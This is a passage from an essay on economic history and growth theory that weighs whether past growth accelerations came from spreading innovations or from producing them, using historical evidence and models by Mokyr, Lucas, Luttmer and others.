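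The extra patents were too few to transform the economy by themselves. A rough calculation suggests that the British total would have been about 7 per cent lower if engineers in the 1840s had patented only as often as other inventors. A large effect on growth would have to come from the quality of engineers' inventions, or from people who invented only because they could make a living from it. Hanlon's growth model shows how a specialised profession could move an economy to a faster growth path, but it does not measure how much of Britain's acceleration engineers caused. There were also too few engineers in the eighteenth century to explain the start of the acceleration. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, instead emphasise skilled craftsmen who adapted and improved new machines.

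The comparison with France is better evidence that the profession mattered. French engineers were also more productive than other inventors, but between 1791 and 1843 their numbers did not take off as those of British engineers did, and many of the engineers who patented in France were British. This difference could help explain why Britain pulled ahead.

Engineers spread techniques as well as producing them. Hanlon compared the biographies of 439 engineers with those of manufacturers, scientists and other inventors, and found that the verb "consult" was more strongly associated with engineers than "patent" or "invent" were. An engineer who designs a pump for a mine and then advises a brewery carries know-how from one industry to another. The rise of engineers is good evidence that invention changed, but it doesn't show that diffusion stayed the same.

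### Why invention paid in Britain

People also need a reason to invent. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British inventors had one because wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that used coal to replace workers could save its owner a lot of money.

Suppose a machine saves 100 days of work a year and burns 10 tonnes of coal. In a country where a day's work costs 2 shillings and a tonne of coal costs 5, the machine saves 200 shillings in wages and uses 50 shillings' worth of coal. In a second country, where a day's work costs 1 shilling and a tonne of coal costs 12, it saves 100 shillings in wages but uses 120 shillings' worth of coal. An inventor in the second country might be just as clever and knowledgeable, but would have no reason to spend years developing the machine.

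This could explain why the machines appeared in Britain first, without assuming that the British were more inventive or better informed. It also gives a reason why the machines spread slowly. A manufacturer in the second country who read a full description of the machine would still not buy one until engineers had made it burn less coal, so better communication would not have helped much. But the same prices encouraged both invention and adoption, so Allen's argument favours production over spread less clearly than it might seem to. It also better explains where and when industrial growth began than why it continued for two centuries, in many countries where coal was not especially cheap.

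### Yudkowsky's account of better thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who debated Hanson in 2008, applied the idea of a changing method of invention to all of human history. In *Surprised by Brains*, he compares human designers with natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex adaptation because it must test variations in living creatures. A person can learn a general lesson from a few designs and use it to rule out many bad ones without testing them. On this view, the first acceleration came from a much better way to search for designs.

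Farming is harder for Yudkowsky to explain, because farmers had much the same brains as foragers. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008) suggests that farming mattered mainly for what it led to. Settled farmers could trade regularly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to specialise. He thinks one person who spends a lifetime on a subject will get further than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it.

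In Kremer's simple model, a hundred times as many people would produce a hundred times as much accumulated design. Yudkowsky doubts that they did, especially before writing was invented. If he is right, the number of people matters less than how they organise their thinking, and Hanlon's engineers would be a later example of the same change.

Scientific knowledge has a similar role in his account. He uses the word "insight" for a discovery, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of later problems easier to solve. Insights can lead to other insights, but people can't repeat the process mechanically, since nobody could get a calculus twice as powerful by repeating what Newton did.

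Yudkowsky presents this history as his interpretation, and the evidence for it is thin. Writing is as much a problem for his view as for Hanson's. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year in the fourth millennium BC, just before writing became established, and slightly more slowly in each of the next two millennia. Growth did not clearly speed up until after 1000 BC. Yudkowsky could reply that very few people could write at first, or that early scribes mostly kept accounts, but either reply would imply that the important change was the spread of writing rather than its invention.

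### The problem of Song China

The main historical objection to the production view is that some societies were very inventive without entering a new growth mode. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the mariner's compass. If faster invention were enough, China should have industrialised centuries before Britain.

Kremer's model suggests that some of the growth occurred but produced more people instead of higher incomes. By his figures, China's population rose from 66 million in 1000 to 105 million in 1100, or about 0.46 per cent a year. That was more than twice the European rate at the time, and China did not grow as fast again until the eighteenth century. World population was only about 360 million in 1200, and Kremer's estimates imply that a population of that size should grow by about 0.2 per cent a year, compared with nearly 0.5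 per cent for the 900 million of 1800. The world may have had too few inventors for sustained growth. This is a reasonable explanation for why the acceleration came late, but not for why it came in Britain, since China still had far more people than all of Europe in 1800.

Another reply is that invaders interrupted China's growth. The Mongol conquests reduced its population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. But growth had already slowed to about 0.09 per cent a year in the twelfth century, so the Mongols cannot be the whole explanation. The Jurchen, who took northern China from the Song in the 1120s, may have contributed to the slowdown.

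Hanlon's account suggests a different answer, which is that the Song had inventions but lacked a profession that would keep producing them. He builds on the historian Joel Mokyr's observation that bursts of invention have happened many times, and that the British one was unusual because it did not die out. However, Hanlon's data cover only Britain and France, so they cannot show whether China had people who did similar work. Allen would argue that labour-saving machines were not profitable in China, which is plausible but would need evidence about Song wages and fuel prices.

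Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear reactors shows how a burst of invention could die out. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction fades if each split causes slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. Suppose that every ten discoveries in a society lead to nine more. A lucky burst of 100 discoveries would then lead to 90, then 81, and eventually to about 1,000 in total before it stopped. If every ten led to eleven, the burst would never stop. A small difference in how people invent could therefore explain why a burst of invention died out in Song China but continued in Britain.

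Yudkowsky points out that discoveries are too different from one another to count this way. Without a count, the only way to tell whether a society was above the threshold is to see whether its growth continued. Hanson's defenders have the same problem when they say that sharing has to pass a threshold, so China does not clearly favor either side.

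## The view that spread and production drive each other

A third view holds that spreading innovations and producing them are not fully separate, because people build new ideas from the ideas they have access to. Spreading techniques more widely therefore also helps people invent, and each invention adds to what can be spread.

### Combining known techniques

Recombination means making new innovations by combining existing ones. Electric lighting, for example, combined the light bulb with a distribution network like those gas companies already ran. In 1990 a flawed mirror blurred the Hubble Space Telescope's images, and scientists sharpened them with mathematical methods later used in medicine. The Norfolk rotation was also a recombination, because farmers already had each of its four crops.

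The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, twenty can form 190, and n can form n(n − 1)/2. If two towns have no contact and each knows ten techniques, all different, they can try 90 pairs between them. A road connecting the towns would let everyone learn all twenty techniques and try 190 pairs. The road would make 100 new combinations possible just by spreading existing knowledge.

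Most of these combinations will be useless, and people have to test them to find the useful ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, based a model of economic growth on this process, which he compared to a research station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by people's capacity to turn ideas into something usable than by the supply of possible ideas. If the two towns can test only 20 pairs a year, the 90 pairs they had before the road would already take four and a half years to test. The road might help them choose better pairs, but it would not increase the number they can test each year.

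Weitzman's model could explain why growth has sometimes accelerated and sometimes held steady. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a society in this model at first has enough resources to investigate every possible new idea, so more ideas lead directly to more innovation and growth speeds up. Eventually there are too many combinations of ideas to investigate them all, and growth depends on how much effort goes into research.

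Even a society that could test every combination of known techniques might not see explosive growth. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models new ideas as random draws from a distribution in which very good ones are extremely rare. In a simple case, each equal step up in quality makes an idea rarer by the same factor. Doubling the number of known techniques then only roughly doubles the quality of the best combination, even though going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of combinations of any size from about a thousand to about a million.

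### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

If testing is the limit, it helps to know in advance which combinations are worth testing. Joel Mokyr's theory of the industrial revolution is largely about how people came to know this. Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, distinguishes propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, or instructions for doing things. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, even if only that the technique works. Norfolk's farmers, for example, could see that grain grew well after clover, but they knew nothing about nitrogen.

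People who don't know why a technique works can improve it only by trial and error. Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, compares this to having to "try every bottle on the shelf", and says that a better understanding of nature at least reduces the number of shelves. Isaac Newton spent years trying to turn base metals into gold, which chemists knew enough not to attempt by the nineteenth century.

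In Mokyr's theory, spread depends on access costs, which are the time, money and effort it takes to obtain knowledge that somebody else has. A society's knowledge includes whatever any of its members knows, but a chemist's discovery is of no use to a bleacher who never hears of it. Bleachers can use the discovery without understanding chemistry if they can find and consult someone who does. Access costs matter more as knowledge grows, because people specialise and each of them knows a smaller share of the total. Printing and the habit of publishing discoveries openly reduced these costs.

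Bleaching was a bottleneck for the textile industry in the late eighteenth century. Mokyr finds it hard to see how the industry would have overcome this if Carl Wilhelm Scheele had not discovered chlorine and Claude Berthollet had not found that it bleaches. He thinks artisans were good at making small improvements to their own craft but poorly placed to borrow ideas from unrelated crafts. Southern and eastern Asia had many highly skilled artisans but no industrial revolution.

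Knowledge also passed from workshops to scientists. People could preserve food by heating it in sealed containers, and protect themselves from smallpox with cowpox, before anyone could explain why either worked. Scientists investigated such puzzles, and their explanations led to further techniques. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) describes how this happened with water wheels. Eighteenth-century physicists lacked a full theory of moving water, and their first predictions about wheels were usually wrong. But the predictions gave engineers such as John Smeaton specific questions to test with models and measurements, and the results helped physicists correct the theory. Traditional wheels had been about 30 to 40 per cent efficient, and the new designs reached 60 to 80 per cent.

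Mokyr uses this feedback to explain why the industrial revolution continued. After 1820, a second wave of improvements spread the new methods to more industries. He can easily imagine Europe instead stopping after it had adopted cotton-spinning machines, cheap wrought iron and stationary steam engines, much as the inventions of the fifteenth century had led to little further progress. Income per head in Britain grew by about 1.1 per cent a year after 1830, although better technology directly accounted for only about a third of that growth.

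The theory also suggests why invention in Song China died out, since its inventors may have known too little about why their techniques worked. But as with Hanson's and Yudkowsky's thresholds, the explanation is circular unless the feedback can be measured independently of growth.

### Looking for the feedback in book titles

Koschnick constructed such a measure from about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Publishers at the time put summaries of about 55 words on title pages, so a title works much like a modern abstract. He compared the meanings of the titles and patent descriptions using a language model trained mainly on historical texts, since a modern model might not match "fire engine" with "steam engine".

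In this method, a title counts as innovative if it resembles later work in its field more than earlier work. Its score is its average similarity to the closest titles of the next 20 years, divided by its average similarity to the closest earlier titles. A book on pumps with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 would score 1.2. A second score measures spillovers, or how much a title drew on the other kind of knowledge. For the pump book, this is its similarity to recent scientific works, divided by the similarity of comparable earlier technical titles to those same works.

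Koschnick then checked whether titles with higher spillover scores were also more innovative, allowing for differences between fields and years. Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative. The relationship began to change in the 1720s and 1730s and was positive from about 1740. By 1760–79, technical works with twice the spillover score had innovation scores about 10.6 per cent higher. For scientific works that drew on technical ones, there was no clear relationship before 1740, but by 1760–79 those with twice the spillover score had innovation scores 8.3 per cent higher. Under Mokyr's theory, the feedback should have turned positive at roughly this time.

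The negative relationship before 1720 is a warning for the spread view, because easier access to knowledge helps inventors only if the knowledge is reliable enough to use. Early scientific ideas were often wrong, and an inventor who relied on them could do worse than one who had never heard of them. The doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum, for example, implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but such pumps failed above about 10 metres.

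A change in how the English wrote could have produced the same pattern, so Koschnick repeated the calculation with subjects that should not have helped inventors, such as poetry, drama and travel writing. None showed a similar rise. He also tested all 44 subjects outside the science and technology groups. In 1760–79, none was as strongly related to innovation in science or technology as the two groups were to each other. In 1740–59, the only exception was medicine, which was more strongly related to innovation in science than technology was. The main results also held when another language model rewrote the titles in a plainer style and replaced more than half the words.

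These checks make a change in writing style an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is limited. Most of the 300,000 titles have nothing to do with science or technology, and the main comparisons use only about 3,000 in each direction. The innovation scores are also noisy. For patents between 1720 and 1799, the correlation between the score and how often later writers cited the patent is only 0.02. Koschnick replies that modern measures of innovation are also weakly correlated, with a correlation of 0.11 between a patent's citations and its market value.

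Koschnick also stresses that his results are associations. An unusually able author might both read widely and write original books, even if the reading didn't cause the originality. The titles also can't show how much new knowledge people produced in total, or whether a patented machine was ever used in a workshop. When he looked at patents by industry, he found no significant relationship in textiles, which is a serious gap because cotton spinning was central to the industrial revolution. He suggests that tinkering may have mattered more there.

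The innovation score partly measures spread, which is the main difficulty in using it to separate spread from production. A title scores highly only if later authors wrote about similar things, so an original proposal that everyone ignored would not score highly. Koschnick's results support the claim that science and technology came to help each other, but they can't show how much of the change came from better ideas and how much from wider readership.

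### When more contact reduces invention

If people invent by recombining what they know, large and well-connected populations should have more complex technology. Kline and Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), using the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, while a baited bamboo crab trap scored 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Societies with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Two earlier studies of continental populations had found no such relationship, but they had no data on how much contact there was between groups.

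Ten societies are a small sample, and the finding is disputed. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion from data on Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects population as an explanation for prehistoric changes in technology. Both sides may be partly right. *Tool use as adaptation* describes research in which population size mattered more among people who produced their own food, while hunter-gatherers in North America had more elaborate tools where food supplies were riskier. The Pacific islanders farmed as well as fished, so they fit this pattern.

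Even if the finding is correct, it is as ambiguous as Kremer's comparison of isolated land masses. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* points out that a large population has more inventors, is less likely to lose skills, and may gain from combining different groups' tools. A count of tools cannot separate these effects.

Derex and Boyd isolated the effect of connection in a laboratory experiment, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to find a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing six ingredients. To find the best cures, they first had to make two intermediate discoveries, A and B. In some groups, all six members could always see one another's results. *Collective minds* describes the other groups as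 three pairs that exchanged members twice. All groups had six members, so any difference between them had to come from how they were connected.

ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that the partly connected groups had a success rate of 58 per cent in finding the most complex remedies, against zero for the fully connected groups. In a fully connected group, everyone can copy whichever solution is currently ahead. If that solution leads to A, the group may never discover B, and so have nothing to combine with A. Separate pairs are more likely to explore in different directions, and a member who changes pairs can bring A and B together.

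The same thing could happen in an economy. In the example of the two towns, the road made 190 pairs possible because the towns had developed different techniques while they were apart. If they had always been in close contact, both might have settled on the same ten techniques, which would allow only 45 pairs. Faster spread can therefore reduce the production of innovations by leaving inventors with fewer different techniques to combine.

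Complete isolation would be no better, since the towns would never combine anything. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found in a simulation that technology accumulated most when a population was neither fully connected nor highly fragmented. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that dense connections protect skills from being lost but reduce variety, so the best arrangement probably depends on whether losing skills or losing variety is the greater danger. Early humans lost skills easily, so for them it may well have been losing skills. That would make Hanson's account of the first acceleration compatible with the experiment.

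People can also learn about a technique without abandoning their own work to copy it. The students had limited time, so copying the leading solution left them less time to explore others. In a larger economy, a few people can keep working on an unpopular approach while everyone else adopts the popular one, and books can preserve methods that nobody uses. Fast spread is most likely to reduce variety when everyone has the same reason to switch at once.

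Too many examples can hinder improvement even when variety is not lost. In an experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found that designs improved along a chain of participants when each could learn from one earlier plane, but not when each could learn from two or four. The larger groups produced more varied planes and gave participants better ones to copy. Participants may have been unable to keep track of so many designs. If so, Weitzman's limit on processing ideas applies to individuals as well as to whole economies.

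Early modern Europe may have had something close to the best arrangement. *Ideas and Economic Growth*, Kling's review of a later book by Mokyr, quotes Mokyr's view that Europe "combined political fragmentation with cultural unity." Scholars across the continent exchanged letters and read the same books, but no government could suppress an idea everywhere, and a thinker in trouble could move to another state. In China, by contrast, ambitious young men prepared for the same civil service examinations, which rewarded them for memorising ancient texts. This would help explain why China's printing presses and canals had less effect than one might expect from the spread view. But Europe and China differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

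### Which link was the bottleneck

If spread and production each depend on the other, there is no general answer to which one causes growth. It still makes sense to ask which step was the bottleneck before each acceleration, and which step people sped up. Imagine a country whose workshops can test 20 combinations a year, of which one in ten works, and whose firms can adopt five new techniques a year. The country gains two techniques a year. Faster adoption would not change this, and neither would better access to foreign ideas, unless it helped inventors choose more promising combinations. Doubling the number of tests would double the gain. But once the workshops were testing more than 50 combinations a year, adoption would become the bottleneck, and only faster spread would increase the gain.

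This could explain why writing had so little immediate effect on growth, since the bottleneck may have been the small number of inventors or a lack of reliable knowledge to write down. But a historian can explain away any awkward case by naming another bottleneck afterwards. There should be independent evidence of a bottleneck, because whatever it holds up tends to accumulate unused. If adoption was the bottleneck, many good techniques should have been known but rarely used, whereas if it was invention, practice should have been close to the best that anyone knew.

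British soda-making is an example of such a backlog. The French chemist Nicolas Leblanc had invented a way to make soda from salt, but according to Mokyr, British manufacturers began to use it on a large scale only in the 1820s. The usual explanation is a high tax on salt, which made Leblanc's soda more expensive than soda from plants. After Parliament repealed the tax, British production grew rapidly, and by the 1850s it was three times that of France. The delay was in adoption, but better communication would not have shortened it.

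The bottleneck can also move from producing an innovation to spreading it, as it did for the threshing machine in the late eighteenth century. The newsletter The Roots of Progress traces the idea of this machine, which separates grain from its husk, to English royal documents of 1636. For more than a century nobody could build a reliable one, because early machines bruised the grain or broke. By the late eighteenth century a few craftsmen could make machines that worked, but they supplied only local farmers. Threshing machines came into wide use around the middle of the nineteenth century, when engineering workshops could build them in quantity and railways could deliver them.

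The newsletter concludes instead that many causes of growth strengthened one another and gradually sped it up. If they all improved at about the same rate, there may have been no single bottleneck. That is more plausible for a smooth acceleration than for Hanson's sudden steps, since a sudden step suggests that something specific had been holding growth back.

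## Whether faster spread alone can raise the growth rate for good

If slow adoption was the bottleneck before one of the past accelerations, faster adoption would have raised output, but it is less clear that output would then have kept growing faster. Economists distinguish a level effect, a one-off rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate. A new growth mode involves a very large growth effect. Industrial economies, for example, have grown about 60 times as fast as farming ones. Hanson's account can therefore be right only if better sharing had a growth effect, and growth theorists disagree about when it can have one.

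### Practice that follows behind the frontier

In the simplest case, everyone uses the best techniques of L years ago. If F(t) is the frontier in year t and A(t) is practice in use, then:

A(t) = F(t − L)

As with the farms that were always 40 years behind, practice keeps pace with the frontier while L is constant and grows faster while L shrinks. By the chain rule:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of F, L years ago) × (1 − dL/dt)

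Here dL/dt is the yearly change in the lag, which is negative when the lag is shrinking.

Suppose that the frontier improves by 2 per cent a year and that better communication cuts the lag between the frontier and practice from 20 years to 5 over 15 years. Because the lag shrinks by one year every year, output grows by about 4 per cent a year during that time. By the end, output is about 35 per cent higher than it would have been with the old lag, the equivalent of 15 extra years of growth at 2 per cent. Growth then returns to 2 per cent. Cutting the lag from 5 years to zero would add another 10 per cent, after which faster spread could add nothing more.

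The gain is small compared with the accelerations Hanson wants to explain. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, so even if the average farmer in 1700 was 1,000 years behind the best methods known, removing that lag would only have about doubled output. By Hanson's count, the industrial economy has doubled ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. To get ten doublings just by catching up with a frontier that moved at farming's pace, people would have had to start 9,000 years behind it. That would mean the best techniques known in 1750 could support a thousand times as much output as the techniques in use.

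The backlog of innovations would also run out quickly. An economy growing at 60 times the farming era's rate by catching up would absorb 60 years of farming-era progress every year, using up a 1,000-year backlog in about 17 years. So in this model, faster spread cannot create a new growth mode by itself.

Faster spread can raise the growth rate for good only if the lag between the best known techniques and common practice has been getting longer. If the lag grows by nine months every year, practice improves at a quarter of the frontier's rate, and keeping the lag constant would make growth four times as fast. But this works only if the frontier was already growing at the faster rate. For this to explain the growth of industrial economies, the best known techniques would have had to double in productivity about every 15 years while farming economies doubled every 900 years, and nothing in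 the historical record suggests that they did.

Real techniques reach different users at different times, so a single lag is a simplification. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps dealt with this in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). After considering a fixed lag, they proposed a second model in which users close a fraction c of the gap between practice and the frontier each year:

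yearly improvement in A = c × (F − A)

Nelson and Phelps thought education raised c by helping people understand and adopt new methods. If the frontier grows at rate g, practice settles at c/(c + g) of the frontier and then grows at g as well. With c at 5 per cent and g at 2 per cent, practice settles at 71 per cent of the frontier. If c rises to 20 per cent, practice eventually reaches 91 per cent. Growth jumps to 8 per cent a year at first, because users are closing a wide gap four times as fast. Ten years later it is about 2.5 per cent and still falling towards 2. Output ends up about 27 per cent above its old path, which is again a level effect.

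Faster spread can add even less when the frontier moves slowly. The farming economy grew by about 0.08 per cent a year. At that pace, farmers who closed just 1 per cent of the gap each year would still have been at 93 per cent of the frontier. Even if techniques spread very slowly, people could use nearly the best ones known, because these changed so little in a lifetime.

### Growth from copying alone

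Robert Lucas reached the opposite conclusion in *Ideas and Growth* (2009). In his model, producers differ in productivity and meet one another at random. A producer who meets a more productive one copies the better method. Output can grow forever without anyone inventing anything, and it grows faster if producers meet more often.

Buera and Lucas (2019) write the process as a single equation. If S is the share of producers above some level of productivity, and a is the rate at which each producer meets others, the equation is equivalent to:

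yearly change in S = a × S × (1 − S)

If S is the share of producers above a given level, the share below it is 1 − S. Each producer below the level meets someone at rate a, and moves above the level if that person is above it, which has probability S. The share S therefore grows at a proportional rate of a(1 − S), which is about a when the level is very high and S is very small.

To get from this to the growth of output, the models need an assumption about how rare the best producers are. The usual one is that productivity has a Pareto tail, in which the share of producers above a level z is proportional to z^(−k). If k is 2, for example, producers above twice a given level are a quarter as common. A smaller k means a thicker tail, with more producers who are far ahead of the rest. The long-run growth rate is then:

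growth rate = a / k

Suppose that a is 4 per cent, so that each producer learns about another's methods once every 25 years on average, and that k is 2. The share of producers above any very high level grows by 4 per cent a year and quadruples in about 35 years. By then, producers above twice that level are as common as producers above the original level were at the start. Productivity has therefore doubled, which is growth of 2 per cent a year. If better roads double the rate of meeting, growth rises to 4 per cent and stays there. In this model, producers would have to meet 60 times as often for growth to be 60 times faster. That is a large increase, but printing, newspapers and railways might conceivably have produced it.

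Later models let people choose how much to learn. In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014), people divide their time between producing and looking for better methods. Someone who learns a better method also gives others more to learn from, but isn't rewarded for what they learn. People therefore search too little, and a subsidy for searching could raise growth. In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (Perla and Tonetti, 2014), firms pay a cost to search for better technology. The least productive firms do the searching, so they can be vital to growth even though they contribute little to current output.

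These models avoid the limits of the lag formula because they assume that the distribution of productivity has no upper limit, so however productive a method is, a few producers already have a better one. Lucas and Moll state this assumption openly, calling the stock of good ideas waiting to be discovered "inexhaustible." In effect, the techniques that most people will use in a thousand years exist from the start, and growth consists of everyone else learning about them.

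### A best technique brings growth to an end

In the simplified county from earlier, one farm in 100 started with the better rotation. If farmers copy one another through random meetings at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the share of farms using the rotation rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about 92 years. If they meet twice as often, it takes about 46 years. In both cases, growth stops when the county reaches 160 sacks per farm. When there is a best technique, the meeting model gives the same result as the lag formula.

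This is now a standard objection. In *Innovation and Imitation*, Benhabib, Brunet and Hager (2020) show that if productivity has an upper limit, imitators catch up with the frontier and have nothing left to imitate. They conclude that the endless tail is more than a convenient simplification. Perla and Tonetti came to accept this about their own model, writing with Jess Benhabib in *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (2014) that growth cannot continue forever without new ideas if the frontier is finite.

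Lucas's defenders could reply that a finite stock might still last a very long time. With a million producers and k equal to 2, the best producer would be roughly a thousand times as productive as the worst. If a is 4 per cent, a method known to one producer in a million would take about 345 years to become common, and growth could continue at about 2 per cent for most of that time. Doubling the rate of meeting would give 4 per cent growth for about 170 years. Both economies would eventually reach the same level of productivity, but somebody looking at a century of data could easily mistake the faster growth for a permanent change in the growth rate.

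So it matters how far ahead the best producers were. The Norfolk rotation's estimated advantage of about 60 per cent is far smaller than a thousandfold. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager also cite research finding that productivity within an industry is mostly in a fairly narrow range, and argue that firms far below the frontier are unlikely to survive competition. Farmers in 1700 faced less competition than modern firms, so the gaps between them may have been wider. Even so, a thousandfold gap between people doing the same work would be extraordinary.

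Luttmer (2020), in *Bounded Learning from Incumbent Firms*, raises a different objection, that such models are compatible with almost any growth rate. With a at 4 per cent, growth is 1 per cent if k is 4 and 3.2 per cent if k is 1.25. The model does not determine k, which describes how productivity happened to be distributed at the start. In these models a wide spread of productivity can speed up growth forever, whereas one would expect the effect to last only until the laggards caught up.

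Luttmer traces the problem to the assumption that producers can copy anyone, however advanced. This is unrealistic, since a medieval farmer who saw a combine harvester could not have built one. In his own model, new firms can copy existing ones only if these are not too far ahead of the least productive firms. As he relaxes this limit, the growth rate approaches a single value, the slowest of the rates possible without a limit. With a tight limit, the economy's overall technology can even regress, although individual firms tend to improve. Faster communication may therefore do little to raise growth if people cannot yet use what they hear about.

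The endless tail could also be shorthand for inventions that the model leaves out. Lucas and Moll tried a version in which people learn from an outside source of ideas as well as from one another. In the long run, the distribution of productivity behaved as it did in the original model. An economist who saw only each firm's productivity could not tell whether firms were using up an old stock of ideas or drawing on new ones. But if the tail stands for new inventions, the model is no longer an example of growth from spread alone.

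### When copying helps people invent

Spread can raise the long-run growth rate without an endless stock of techniques if producers also make their own discoveries. Luttmer (2012), in *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, combines imitation with random changes in firms' productivity. For example, a farm's productivity might change by about 10 per cent in a typical year, with a fall as likely as a rise. The typical farm would not improve without copying, but copying spreads the lucky changes and eliminates the unlucky ones, so the next round of changes starts from a better base. The economy therefore grows faster in the long run than the average firm would through its own innovation, even if no firm starts far ahead.

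Benhabib, Brunet and Hager relate models of this kind to an equation that the mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov studied in 1937. In the simplest case, the long-run growth rate is:

growth rate = m + s × √(2a)

Here m is the average rate at which producers improve without copying, s is the typical size of the random changes, and a is again the rate of meeting. If m is zero, s is 10 per cent and a is 4 per cent, output grows by about 2.8 per cent a year. In this example, growth would be zero without random changes, because there would be nothing new to copy, or without meetings, because the good changes would not spread.

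This model is probably the best theoretical support for Hanson, because it fits his view that most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing. In the model, faster spread permanently raises growth even though individual producers are no more inventive. But growth rises only with the square root of a, the rate at which producers meet. Doubling the growth rate takes four times as many meetings, and making growth 60 times faster takes 3,600 times as many. Contact between producers is unlikely to have increased that much during the industrial revolution, so larger or more frequent discoveries would have had to account for part of the acceleration.

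*Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) models firms that choose whether to innovate, adopt a better technology or keep the one they have. Innovation widens the distribution of productivity by moving some firms further ahead, and adoption narrows it by helping firms that are behind catch up. In the long run the two forces balance. If the frontier is finite but expanding, average productivity cannot grow faster than the frontier forever, because it would eventually overtake the frontier. Cheaper adoption raises the level of productivity by bringing the average closer to the frontier, but it can change long-run growth only by changing how much firms innovate.

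Faster spread could strengthen or weaken the incentive to innovate. An innovator who can charge others for using a new technique will earn more if many firms can adopt it, and so has more reason to innovate. But a firm that can cheaply copy a rival next year has less reason to pay for research now.

Benhabib, Brunet and Hager describe a simpler model in which firms stand on a ladder. In each period, some firms innovate and climb one rung, while firms left at the bottom either copy a firm above them or leap past the leaders. The highest and lowest occupied rungs both move up by one each period. The pattern of copying affects how many firms are on each rung, but not how fast the firms climb as a group.

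In Luttmer's 2012 model, by contrast, faster copying can raise the growth rate permanently, because any firm that catches up might make the next advance. More copying puts more firms near the frontier, which makes it more likely that one of them will make an exceptionally lucky improvement. This requires firms to be able to improve the techniques they copy. That was probably true of farmers who adopted a neighbour's crop rotation, but less true of mill hands who ran a machine they could not have built.

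These models disagree because they differ on two conditions. Faster spread can raise the growth rate for good only if it also helps people produce innovations, or if the stock of unused better techniques is so large that it practically never runs out. Such a large stock looks implausible for farming and industry, because the best techniques would have had to be very far ahead of ordinary practice. It is much more plausible that faster spread helps people produce innovations, either through recombination or through Luttmer's lucky accidents.

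Even if faster spread raises the growth rate for good, the effect may be too small to explain the acceleration from farming to industry. Suppose that inventors can build only on techniques in common use, so that the frontier's growth rate is proportional to A/F, the ratio of the technology in common use to the frontier. In a farming economy that doubles every 900 years and is 1,000 years behind its frontier, this ratio is a little under a half. Removing the lag would raise the ratio to 1 and slightly more than double the growth rate for good. The economy would then double about every 420 years, compared with every 15 under industry. For removing the lag to shorten the doubling time to 15 years, growth would have to be proportional to more than the fifth power of the ratio, which means that a 10 per cent rise in the ratio would make growth more than 60 per cent faster.

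Trade economists also build a link between spread and invention into their models. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, assume that producers get ideas from the goods they import. When they simulate a split of the world into two trading blocs, some regions lose as much as 12 per cent of their welfare. The losses are much smaller if ideas do not travel with goods. They set the strength of this link to match past economic growth, so their result shows how much welfare can depend on the link but is not independent evidence that it exists.

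The first acceleration is a better case for Hanson, because the lag formula assumes that people never lose techniques, and early humans often did. In the earlier example of skills passed down between generations, better copying had a growth effect, turning steady decline into lasting growth, because it preserved the frontier itself. By the eighteenth century, with writing and hundreds of millions of people, techniques were much less likely to disappear, so there was far less to gain from preserving them.

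## What the historical record says about timing

Theory can show when spreading innovations faster would permanently raise growth, but historical dates are needed to test whether it did, and they can do so only partly. If faster spread caused the past accelerations, large improvements in communication should have led to lasting rises in growth. If faster production of innovations caused them, invention should have sped up shortly before output did. Spread and production might also have sped up together, as the third view predicts.

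The timing check works properly only for the industrial revolution, which is a single case, because nobody can date the early trade in seeds or improvements in copying among early humans precisely enough. Voth points out in *Culture and the Great Escape* that a country can go first only once, which limits how far statistics can decide between rival explanations. Productivity is a better guide than income per head to when growth accelerated, because better techniques in farming economies mostly led to more people.

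### When English productivity began to grow

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using real wages and population. Land was limited, so extra workers pushed wages down unless techniques improved. From how wages and population changed after the Black Death of 1348, comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they infer that 10 per cent more people would cut real wages by about 6 per cent. If the population grew by 10 per cent but wages held steady, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent.

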